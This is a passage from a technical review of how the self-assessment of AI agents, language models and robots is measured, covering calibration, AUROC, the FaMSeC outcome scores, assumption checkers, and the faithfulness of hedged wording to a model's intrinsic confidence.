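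The method assumes that the models act on the probabilities they state. A model that acted on a lower, more accurate probability than it stated would make the same choices without being risk-averse. The prompt may also have contributed to these choices, since it told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Every exercise was one that either all the models had solved or all had failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks of medium difficulty, which an engineer would probably find hardest to judge.

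### Estimates during the attempt

Barkan and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, whose answer key is partly faulty, and after every tool call asked the model to estimate its chance of success. They expected the estimates to improve as the models read the code and tried things out, but most models' estimates didn't. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. After submitting their patches, four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better than they had after their first tool call.

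The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the attempt and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising on the failed tasks until the gap closed. Several Sonnet models regained some ability to tell solved tasks from failed ones when the researchers asked them to reflect on the patch they had submitted.

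In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence fell during the run on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell by similar amounts whether or not the run succeeded. For Opus 4.5, the drop was slightly larger on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Stopping runs whenever Opus 4.5's confidence fell sharply would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as often as failed ones.

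A difference in design may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work gave the estimate. In Kaddour and colleagues', a separate agent, prompted to look for signs of confusion, read the unfinished run. Average confidence for Opus 4.5 then jumped from 17% three-quarters of the way through to 61% for the finished patch, which shows none of the errors and dead ends that fill an unfinished run.

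*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web for the answer to an obscure question. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted 646 questions from three benchmarks eight times each and stated their confidence at every step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 at the 90% mark, but reached 0.85 at the last step. Combining stated confidence with measures based on token probabilities did not improve the early predictions.

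The researchers argue that this happens because agents often abandon one line of search for another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and finished at 95%. A rule that stopped runs at 55% would have ended this one just before it succeeded. Agents changed direction in this way in 87% of runs on one benchmark, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5.

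The final AUROC of 0.85 is far higher than any that Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents achieved in their after-the-fact reviews. One likely reason is that a research agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while a coding agent can't see the tests that will be used to judge its patch. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway.

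The studies above all rely on prompting, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training agents to predict at each step whether the whole task will succeed, using the results of their own practice runs. It reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. Evaluators of such an agent should check AUROC as well as calibration, since training could improve calibration just by teaching the agent its overall success rate.

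### Lower confidence or better information

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, which had been too high. Kaddour and colleagues call this a shift if every estimate falls by the same amount, say 12 points. The average then moves closer to the success rate, but the engineer knows no more about which patches to reject. They call it a signal if estimates fall more for bad patches than for good ones, say by 18 points rather than 5, which makes the estimates more useful for telling the two apart. To distinguish a shift from a signal, they compared how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

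| Reviewer | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt only shifted the estimates. For the other two models, it seems to have added some information. An ordinary reviewer gave one failed patch an 85% chance of success, while a bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would drop the new data. But with only 22 successes for Gemini 3 Pro and 27 for Opus 4.5, neither model's difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

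If a prompt only shifts the estimates, recalibration can correct them better. The bug-hunting prompt reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence by about 12 points and its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which fits the size of the correction to past results, reduced ECE to 0.01.

The figure of 0.01 is probably too optimistic. Chance alone would usually leave a larger gap on 100 new tasks, so the curve was probably fitted and scored on the same results. Recalibration also leaves AUROC at 0.58, so the corrected estimates still help little in choosing between patches. The bug-hunting prompt costs more per review ($0.52 instead of $0.23), but it needs no past results, so it suits an engineer who has just started using an agent.

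A second opinion from another model may not help much either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction about the agent's success for 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, but 38% of those predictions were right.

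Suvarna and colleagues got more encouraging results for reviewers. For each task, a reviewer read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and scored each attempt. The researchers then checked whether the top-scoring attempt had succeeded. On TBLite, random choice would pick a successful attempt 42% of the time and a perfect reviewer would do so 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 54%. Because all the attempts were at the same task, the reviewers couldn't do well just by recognizing easy tasks, so they must have learned something from the logs. Their scores could still be far too high, and on one task Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

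### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Larger models don't reliably assess themselves better. In Barkan and colleagues' Python exercises, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, the smallest of the five models, Qwen3.5-27B, had a final AUROC of 0.92, and the largest, Kimi K2.6, had 0.79.

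GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the two small models on terminal tasks, but that comparison includes only one large model. All three also gave fairly similar estimates, so whichever model succeeded most often would appear least overconfident. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no detectable difference between frontier and small models in how accurately they described their own behavior on four text-based evaluations (difference 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.17). When the frontier models could see the test items, their predictions fitted smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Larger models may therefore be getting better at judging tasks and guessing what AI systems generally do without learning much about themselves in particular.

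The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. Barkan and colleagues found that they did no better than other models on SWE-bench Verified, and sometimes worse. On LifeEval, reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15, and a hard-easy slope of 0.17 compared with 0.73. Some of this advantage may come from remembering the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for values from the tables, and it found strong signs of them in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's.

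Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 showed almost no such signs, yet their slopes, 0.18 and 0.33, were still below those of five of the six chat models. So reasoning models probably have some advantage on this kind of question, though not on every task. When Michael and colleagues presented ready-made answers, 52% of them correct, and asked for the probability that each was right, Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%.

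Agents can also be asked to predict how long a task will take, which matters when the work has a deadline. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three models released since mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict their running times on 222 tasks, and the predictions were mostly too long. In an earlier trial, two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, but Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5. As a result, 64% of Opus 4.8's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's predictions were more accurate mainly because it happened to usually take about an hour and a half.

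In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. For the other 87, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%. After about three weeks of work, it had settled nine of them, or 10%, and a proof-checking program had verified the results.

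Letting the model choose the problems probably widened this gap, because a model that lists problems it thinks it can solve will tend to include ones it overrates. Its estimates were still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives an interval for AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because the successes were not independent: two came from one argument and three from another.

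## Testing robots and other systems whose success comes in degrees

A software patch either passes its tests or fails them, but a delivery can arrive late, be missing half the goods, or arrive on time at twice the usual cost. For tasks like delivery, the evaluator needs a forecast of the whole range of outcomes and a standard for which ones are good enough.

### One forecast, several standards

Suppose a delivery robot simulates its route many times. The trip takes 20 minutes in 50% of the runs, 30 minutes in 30% and 50 minutes in 20%, for an average of 29 minutes. Whether the robot is competent depends on what the customer expects.

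The simplest comparison is the share of runs that meet the standard, but this treats a delivery that is one minute late like one that is an hour late. To take the size of the miss into account, the evaluator can compute two averages over all runs: the minutes to spare (G, counting late runs as zero) and the minutes late (L, counting punctual runs as zero). With a limit of 35 minutes, G = 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 9 and L = 0.2 × 15 = 3. A score between −1 and 1 then combines them:

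score = (G − L) / (G + L)

| Time limit | Runs that meet it | G | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 80% | 17 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 35 minutes | 80% | 9 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 25 minutes | 50% | 2.5 | 6.5 | −0.44 |

The robot and its forecast are the same in every row, but the robot is competent only if the limit is 35 minutes rather than 25. Extending the limit from 35 to 45 minutes doesn't change the share of runs that finish on time, but it raises the score because the late runs are now 5 minutes late instead of 15.

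### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) adapted this score from ratios that financial analysts use to compare an investment's gains and losses against a target. The score is part of their Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) framework.

The framework is mainly for systems that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for each step. A program called a solver searches the model for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. FaMSeC scores five factors:

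- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the system has turned the user's wishes into the right goals and rewards.
- **Model validity:** whether the model matches what happens in the world.
- **Solver quality:** whether the policy is about as good as a better-equipped solver would find.
- **Outcome assessment:** whether the policy leads to acceptable results.
- **Past experience:** how this system, or a similar one, has done on related tasks.

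Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods only for solver quality and outcome assessment. Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step on the road. If the supervisor sets the standard at a total score of zero, the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten steps to meet it. The truck's software computes a policy, simulates it many times, records each run's total, and calculates the outcome score from how far the totals fall above and below the standard.

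On one road network, 10,000 simulated runs produced a cluster of deliveries and a slightly larger cluster of captures, so the score was below zero. The policy was optimal for the model, so the low score was due to the roads and starting positions. In a separate comparison of three networks, the score was higher when the truck had more escape routes.

The supervisor sees a score from −1 to 1. A score of −1 means the truck is certain to fall short of the standard, and 0 means it will break even on average. Israelsen and colleagues describe a score of 1 as certainty of far exceeding the standard, but under their formula a robot that always arrives one minute early also scores 1, because it has no losses.

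Scores between the extremes are easy to misread. In the table above, a score of 0.50 goes with an 80% chance of success, not 50%. A positive score means only that the average outcome beats the standard, because G − L always equals the difference between the two (35 − 29 = 6 in the second row). A robot that is 5 minutes late nine times in ten and an hour early the tenth time scores 0.14, which would mislead a customer who needs punctual deliveries. The share of runs that meet the standard should therefore appear next to the score.

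Where only success or failure matters, an evaluator can apply the framework by counting successes and failures and ignoring margins. The score is then 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, so an 80% chance gives 0.6. The evaluator can convert this score back into a probability and test its calibration like that of any other stated confidence. The same approach works for a whole forecast. The robot in the table forecasts a 50% chance of arriving within 25 minutes and an 80% chance of arriving within 35. An evaluator can calculate a separate Brier score for each time limit over a set of real deliveries, since a robot could be well calibrated for one limit and poorly calibrated for the other.

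Some tasks have several outcomes that matter at once. The supervisor can rank combinations of these outcomes and choose the lowest acceptable rank. For example, a full load on time might rank 3, a full load late 2, a partial load 1 and nothing 0. This ranking treats each step down as equally bad, which may not be true. The alternative is to score time, damage and cost separately.

A supervisor can't tell from a low outcome score alone what caused it. Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver too early on a road network that the truck could handle well with a fully computed policy, and every simulated run ended below the standard. The score of −1 was a correct forecast for that policy, but a supervisor might have concluded that the roads were impassable.

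The solver-quality score addresses this by comparing the truck's solver with a trusted one with more computing power. Because the trusted solver may be too slow to use on the truck, the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict the rewards it would get on new ones. The score depends on how far the two solvers' reward distributions differ and which has the higher average. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the solvers are equally good.

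Two tests compared solvers directly, without the neural networks. On a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only the solvers that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it. Those that looked 7 or 10 ahead did very badly, though one that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers with moderate foresight could predict the gang's approach but then made the truck hesitate, which added delay penalties. A truck running the same software could therefore be competent in one town but not in a larger one.

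Israelsen and colleagues recommend reporting at least the outcome and solver scores together. For a single summary, they suggest several options, including the lowest factor score. All these demonstrations took place in simulation, where the truck's model of the gang was essentially right. The scores behaved as intended, but the accuracy of a forecast for real roads depends on the accuracy of the model, and model validity is one of the factors that still lack a finished method. As a partial remedy, the robot can monitor how improbable its observations are under the model and recompute its outcome score when one is very improbable.

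### Tracking whether assumptions hold

Assumption-alignment tracking looks for the source of such surprises. Designers list the assumptions that the robot's decision-making algorithms rely on, such as that the camera shows the robot's true position. They then write a small program, called a checker, to monitor each one. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, describe how the checkers' readings become a probability of success. The robot predicts its total cost, which could be the time taken:

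predicted total cost = cost so far + planned remaining cost × η

The planned remaining cost is what the robot's planner calculates if every assumption holds. The factor η (eta) is how much the remaining cost grows when some assumptions fail. The robot estimates η from past situations in which the checkers gave similar readings.

Suppose a robot has a limit of 120 seconds, has used 40 and plans to finish in 50 more. It will succeed if η, the ratio of actual to planned remaining time, is at most (120 − 40)/50 = 1.6. If η was 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.4 in the five most similar past situations, four of the five would have met the limit, so the robot estimates its chance of success at 80%.

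Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot relies on a huge number of assumptions, that checking them all could take more computing than making the decisions, and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. They add that a broken assumption may change the odds without determining the result, since the truck could still succeed if the gang's motorcycles broke down. The last point applies less to the version that Cao and colleagues describe, which learns from experience how much each pattern of readings affects the cost. But if nobody wrote a checker for icy floors, a robot on ice may have the same readings as one on dry ground and give the same estimate.

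Cao and colleagues added a second-level assessor that estimates whether the robot's first prediction is right. If the first-level chance of success is above 50%, the robot predicts success, and otherwise it predicts failure. The second level then gives a probability that this prediction is correct, based on four inputs:

- how closely the current readings resemble those in the training data
- how sure the first level is
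- the cost so far as a share of the predicted total
- the percentage of the task already done.

The tests used a simulated robot that had to reach its charger within a time limit, and a real Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine colored blocks on a table. To produce failures, the researchers disturbed the simulated robot's camera, steering and speed, and made the arm's camera fail. The table gives AUROC followed by ECE.

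| Assessor | Navigation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916, 9.2% | 0.774, 24.4% |
| First level with extra training data | 0.985, 3.9% | 0.886, 17.1% |
| Second level | 0.939, 0.7% | 0.948, 2.6% |

The AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.948 on the block task measure different things, so the rise from one to the other does not show a gain in discrimination. The first level's AUROC measures how well it separates successful trials from failed ones, and the second level's measures how well it separates the first level's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. If the first level gives the robot a 10% chance of success and the robot fails, the second level should give a high number, because the prediction of failure was correct.

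A fairer comparison would turn the second level's output back into a chance of success. If the second level assigns a 90% chance that a prediction of failure is right, the implied chance of success is 10%, and an evaluator could compute AUROC from these implied chances. Cao and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

The second level also had more training data. When the researchers gave the first level the same extra data, its AUROC on the navigation task rose to 0.985, but its calibration remained worse than the second level's. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the original first level, trained without the extra data, to 0.7%, equal to the second level's. So for navigation, more data and a simple correction might do as well as a second assessor. The case for the second level is stronger on the block task, where the first level still had an ECE of 17.1% after training on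 the extra data.

Two of the four inputs track how far the task has progressed. Predictions are probably easier to get right near the end of a task than at the start, so part of the second level's AUROC may come from recognizing late readings. Computing AUROC separately for early, middle and late readings would show how much. The test sets contain 31,486 readings for navigation and 5,612 for the blocks, but readings from the same trial share one outcome, so they provide less information than the same number of independent readings would.

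### Predicting success on new tasks

A robot that estimates its chances of success from similar past situations has little evidence to use when the task is new. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) trained agents to predict their own success and to keep updating those predictions as they practiced unfamiliar tasks.

One version controls a simulated robot arm using a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe and what reward it will get after each action. Valiente and Pilly added five outputs that forecast which fifth of the time limit the arm will succeed in, if any. If all five are near 1, the forecast is success in the first fifth, and if all five are near 0, it is failure. The agent also uses these outputs to choose its actions, by adjusting its internal state in whatever direction raises their sum.

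The arm trained on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then had 20 practice episodes on each of ten new ones, such as pulling a lever. Its predictions of success on the new tasks had an accuracy of 92% and an AUROC of 0.95. The researchers compared these with reward forecasts from Dreamer-v3, the system on which they had built the arm's world model. Those forecasts had an accuracy of 39% and an AUROC of 0.63. The comparison is hard to interpret because Dreamer-v3 was forecasting reward, not success. Dreamer-v3 also solved none of the new tasks, and calculating AUROC requires both successes and failures, so it is unclear where the successes behind the 0.63 came from.

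A second version adds a small success predictor to a language model that plays a text game about household chores. On 134 new tasks, the predictor's AUROC rose from 0.66 before any practice to 0.93 after five practice episodes per task. This suggests that the system had only a modest ability to judge tasks it had never attempted, and that its self-knowledge came largely from trying them.

Prediction accuracy on these tasks rose from 60% to 85%, which is less impressive than it looks because the agent usually succeeded, completing 84% of episodes before practice and 90% after. Valiente and Pilly scored several predictions per episode, and failed episodes contribute more of them because they last longer. Their figures for episode length imply that, even with this extra weight on failures, a predictor that always forecast success would have been right about 77% of the time before practice and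 85% after.

The main results include no measure of calibration, which matters here because the agent acts on its own estimates. In the household game, the agent compares several plans and follows the one with the highest predicted chance of success. Choosing this way favors plans the predictor has overrated, so the estimates for chosen plans will tend to be too high even if the estimates for all plans are right on average. An evaluator should score the estimates for chosen plans separately.

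### Timing, warnings and declined tasks

How useful a robot's self-assessment is depends on when it comes, though timing hardly matters for a model that answers trivia questions. Norton and colleagues include several measures that take timing into account.

The first measure compares predicted with actual completion time. If the gearbox robot predicts that filling a bin will take 10 minutes and it takes 14, the error is 4 minutes. The robot can also compare its prediction with a time limit before it starts, and look for another plan if the task would take too long. An evaluator should report both the typical size and the direction of the errors. The same measure can be applied to failures by comparing the predicted time of failure with the actual time.

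Forecasting time is the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure. If the robot warns 20 seconds before it drops a bin, someone may be able to catch it, but one second is too short. Norton and colleagues suggest measuring this interval at several levels of confidence. A robot that warns at the slightest doubt will give long notice of every failure but also raise many false alarms, so evaluators should report the false-alarm rate along with the interval.

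Another measure counts how often a robot's performance leaves an acceptable range, called its performance envelope. The range can come from fixed limits, from the robot's own history, or from how close it is to breaking a constraint. It can also depend on whether the assumptions behind the robot's safety checks still hold, which overlaps with assumption-alignment tracking. A count of violations measures performance more than self-knowledge, because a robot that performs poorly may still have predicted that it would. To test self-assessment, the evaluator has to compare the violations the robot predicted with those that occurred.

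Developers can also train a robot on risk-averse reward, the payoff measure that counts declined tasks, so that it learns when to decline. The total depends heavily on the points assigned to each outcome. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for lifting a bin safely and loses 4 for dropping it. If declining scores 0, a robot that declines every bin beats one that tries to lift every bin and succeeds 75% of the time, which averages −0.25 points per bin. If the robot loses 0.5 points for declining because a person has to lift the bin, the one that tries every bin scores higher.

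Norton and colleagues caution, without naming individual metrics, that some of their metrics have not yet been robustly validated in experiments and that the newly proposed ones may be less well defined than the rest. Other metrics have a substantial record, but in different contexts. An evaluator who adopts any of them should therefore first check that it distinguishes robots already known to judge themselves well from those known to do so badly.

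## Checking confidence expressed in words against the model's own uncertainty

Language models often express doubt in words, such as "I think" or "probably", without giving a number. An evaluator can still check whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty, but she needs to measure both the decisiveness of the wording and the model's intrinsic confidence.

### From a sentence to a score

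Most studies of this question build on a procedure from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Suppose a user asks about Barack Obama. The model replies flatly that he is an American politician, then adds that his birth year was probably 1961, though it can't be certain. The evaluator takes five steps:

1. Split the response into assertions. Here there are two, that Obama is an American politician and that he was born in 1961.
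2. Rate the decisiveness of each assertion. This is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, going only by the wording. A second language model acts as the judge, and might give 1.0 to the politician and 0.5 to the birth year.
3. Ask the model the same question 20 more times.
4. Estimate the intrinsic confidence in each assertion as the share of new answers that don't contradict it. If no answer disputes that Obama is a politician, that assertion gets 1.0. If four of the 20 give another birth year, 1961 gets 0.8.
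5. Subtract the absolute difference between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence from 1, and average over the assertions.

The politician scores 1 and the birth year scores 1 − |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.7, so the response scores 0.85. In general, for n assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The score falls if the model hedges when it is sure or fails to hedge when it is unsure. The formula doesn't include the correct answer.

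Both measurements depend on the evaluator's choices. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked a judge whether each new answer supports the assertion, and counted an answer as half support if it didn't address the assertion. If 12 new answers support an assertion, four contradict it and four don't address it, the 2024 procedure gives an intrinsic confidence of 0.8 and the *MetaFaith* procedure gives 0.7.

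Scores for how confident an answer sounds can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues added common hedges to 300 answers and compared the judge's ratings with survey data on how people interpret those hedges. Ratings from their own judge and prompt correlated with the human ratings at 0.665, compared with 0.210 for a 2024 scoring set-up. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, and evaluators should first check their own judge against human ratings.

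### Averaging over confidence levels

Suppose a model makes 100 assertions without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. Its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 for 90 of them and 0.2 for the other 10. The average faithfulness is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The model scores this high because it was rarely unsure, even though it didn't hedge when it was.

Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) gives every level of confidence the same weight. The evaluator sorts responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then averages those bin scores. The example has only two groups, which score 1.0 and 0.2, so the result is 0.60.

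A model that always sounds certain scores 1 − |1 − c| = c at each level of confidence c. Averaged evenly over c from 0 to 1, its score is 0.5, which is why Yona and colleagues use that value as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence. They also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, which is correct only if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random. If it picks uniformly between 0 and 1, it scores about 0.67.

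A model that words every answer to sound 50% sure does better still. It is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75, although readers can't tell from its hedges which answers it is more sure of. A rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that the model hedges more. To rule this out, an evaluator can also report the rank correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, which doesn't rise when a model hedges every answer more.

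The metric also needs responses at every level of confidence. If all ten confidence bins contain responses, even wording that matches the model's confidence as badly as possible can't score much below 0.25. But Liu and colleagues report 0.00 for two models on one dataset, probably because most of the bins were empty.

### Prompting and training models to hedge

With an ordinary prompt, the five Gemini and GPT models in the 2024 study never hedged, and their cMFG scores on two sets of factual questions were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers asked the models to hedge, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70. Decisiveness still correlated only weakly with intrinsic confidence, because the models hedged some answers that they gave every time and didn't hedge others that they often changed.

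Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Even with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, no model averaged more than 0.62.

The paper's own method, MetaFaith, uses a system prompt that describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, it raised cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-Mini and from 0.60 to about 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 83% of comparisons, annotators preferred MetaFaith's responses to those produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

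When the researchers removed the description and kept the examples of hedging, the four models still achieved between half and about three quarters of the gain from the full prompt. The description seems to help, but much of the effect comes from supplying the phrases. Because none of the four scored above 0.75 with the full prompt, cMFG alone can't show that their hedges had become more informative.

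The same study tested whether methods that align confidence with correctness also make wording more faithful. Two of the three methods cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. Some of that drop may again come from empty bins, because most of these scores are below the minimum of about 0.25 for a full set of bins. The third, temperature scaling, adjusts confidence with a single number fitted to past results. It raised cMFG in eight of 16 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in five. It seems safe to conclude that better calibration doesn't guarantee more faithful wording, but the evidence that it makes wording less faithful is weaker.

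Fine-tuning has produced larger gains than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and estimated the model's intrinsic confidence in each answer from the others. They then had another model add a matching hedge, such as "likely" for a confidence of 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" above 0.90. They trained the original model on the hedged answers, without needing to know which answers were right.

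For three open models, cMFG on PopQA rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. One of them, OLMo2 13B, reached 0.78 and scored almost as high on two other question sets, while its accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Its hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain", so it didn't get that score by hedging every answer the same way.

Wording that matches a model's uncertainty can still be strange. After the training, OLMo2 13B used "impossible" in about a third of its answers on PopQA, because the researchers had assigned that word to any confidence of 0.1 or less. When asked who had directed a film, the model once answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. A model that names someone different each time it is asked has no particular evidence against any of them. "I don't know, but one guess is Bryan Elsley" would describe its uncertainty better.

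### Whether hedges have stable meanings

cMFG compares a model's words with how people interpret them. But a model might use "perhaps" only when it is 90% sure, and if it did so consistently, a regular user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker standard on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it.

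Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers applied them to a different dataset, the typical error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, although the models' confidence in individual answers generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

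The order of the hedges looked more stable, but largely because the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. With it included, the average rank correlation between pairs of datasets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without it, the correlations dropped to 0.39 and 0.27. Some models were exceptions, such as Qwen3-1.7B, which stayed at 0.78. For most models, a reader can learn much more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it used.

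A prompt like MetaFaith's didn't fix this. In all four models Liu and Cohan tried it on, the hedges became harder to distinguish by how confident the model was when it used them.

### Three estimates for one reasoning trace

Reasoning models are harder to test because they write thousands of words before answering and take a different route each time. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, split each written trace into steps and had a judge rate the decisiveness of every step. They then estimated the model's intrinsic confidence in three ways:

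- Sampling: they restarted the model just before the step ten times and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.
- Token probabilities: they measured how strongly the model favored a few possible next words over the rest.
- Hidden states: they combined token probabilities within a step, using the model's hidden states to weight them, and carried the result forward so that early doubts lowered the confidence in later steps.

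On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the average decisiveness of QwQ-32B was 0.55. Its average confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by sampling and 0.82 by hidden states. The model therefore sounded slightly or much less sure than it was, depending on the estimate. The choice of estimate also affected which model looked more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B by token probabilities and hidden states, but slightly lower by sampling.

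Some of this disagreement comes from the scales. The raw measure based on token probabilities has no upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would have lowered most values by a fifth and changed the faithfulness scores without any change in the model or its words. Kim and Kang also found that token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. But rank correlations, which don't depend on these scaling choices, differed too. Across whole traces, the correlation with decisiveness was 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.10 for sampling.

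Training a model to reason changed its tone more than its confidence. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as the traces filled with hesitation and self-correction, while confidence measured from token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A MetaFaith-style prompt made reasoning models more accurate on average but left their faithfulness about the same.

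These scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 baseline. Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence that each model used, because many bins would otherwise have been empty. A model whose confidence never drops below 0.7 can therefore sound certain throughout and still score about 0.85. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got one of the highest scores in the study, 0.91, on competition mathematics, where its average decisiveness was 0.97 and its confidence, measured from its hidden states, was 0.94.

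### Probes of a model's activations

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input, without changing the model. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. They trained the probe to predict whether each forecast would be right, then compared its output with the probability the model stated.

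On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044 and the stated probabilities 0.093. The stated probabilities were nearly right below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts that the model put at about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 only 44% of the time. The AUROC was almost the same, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

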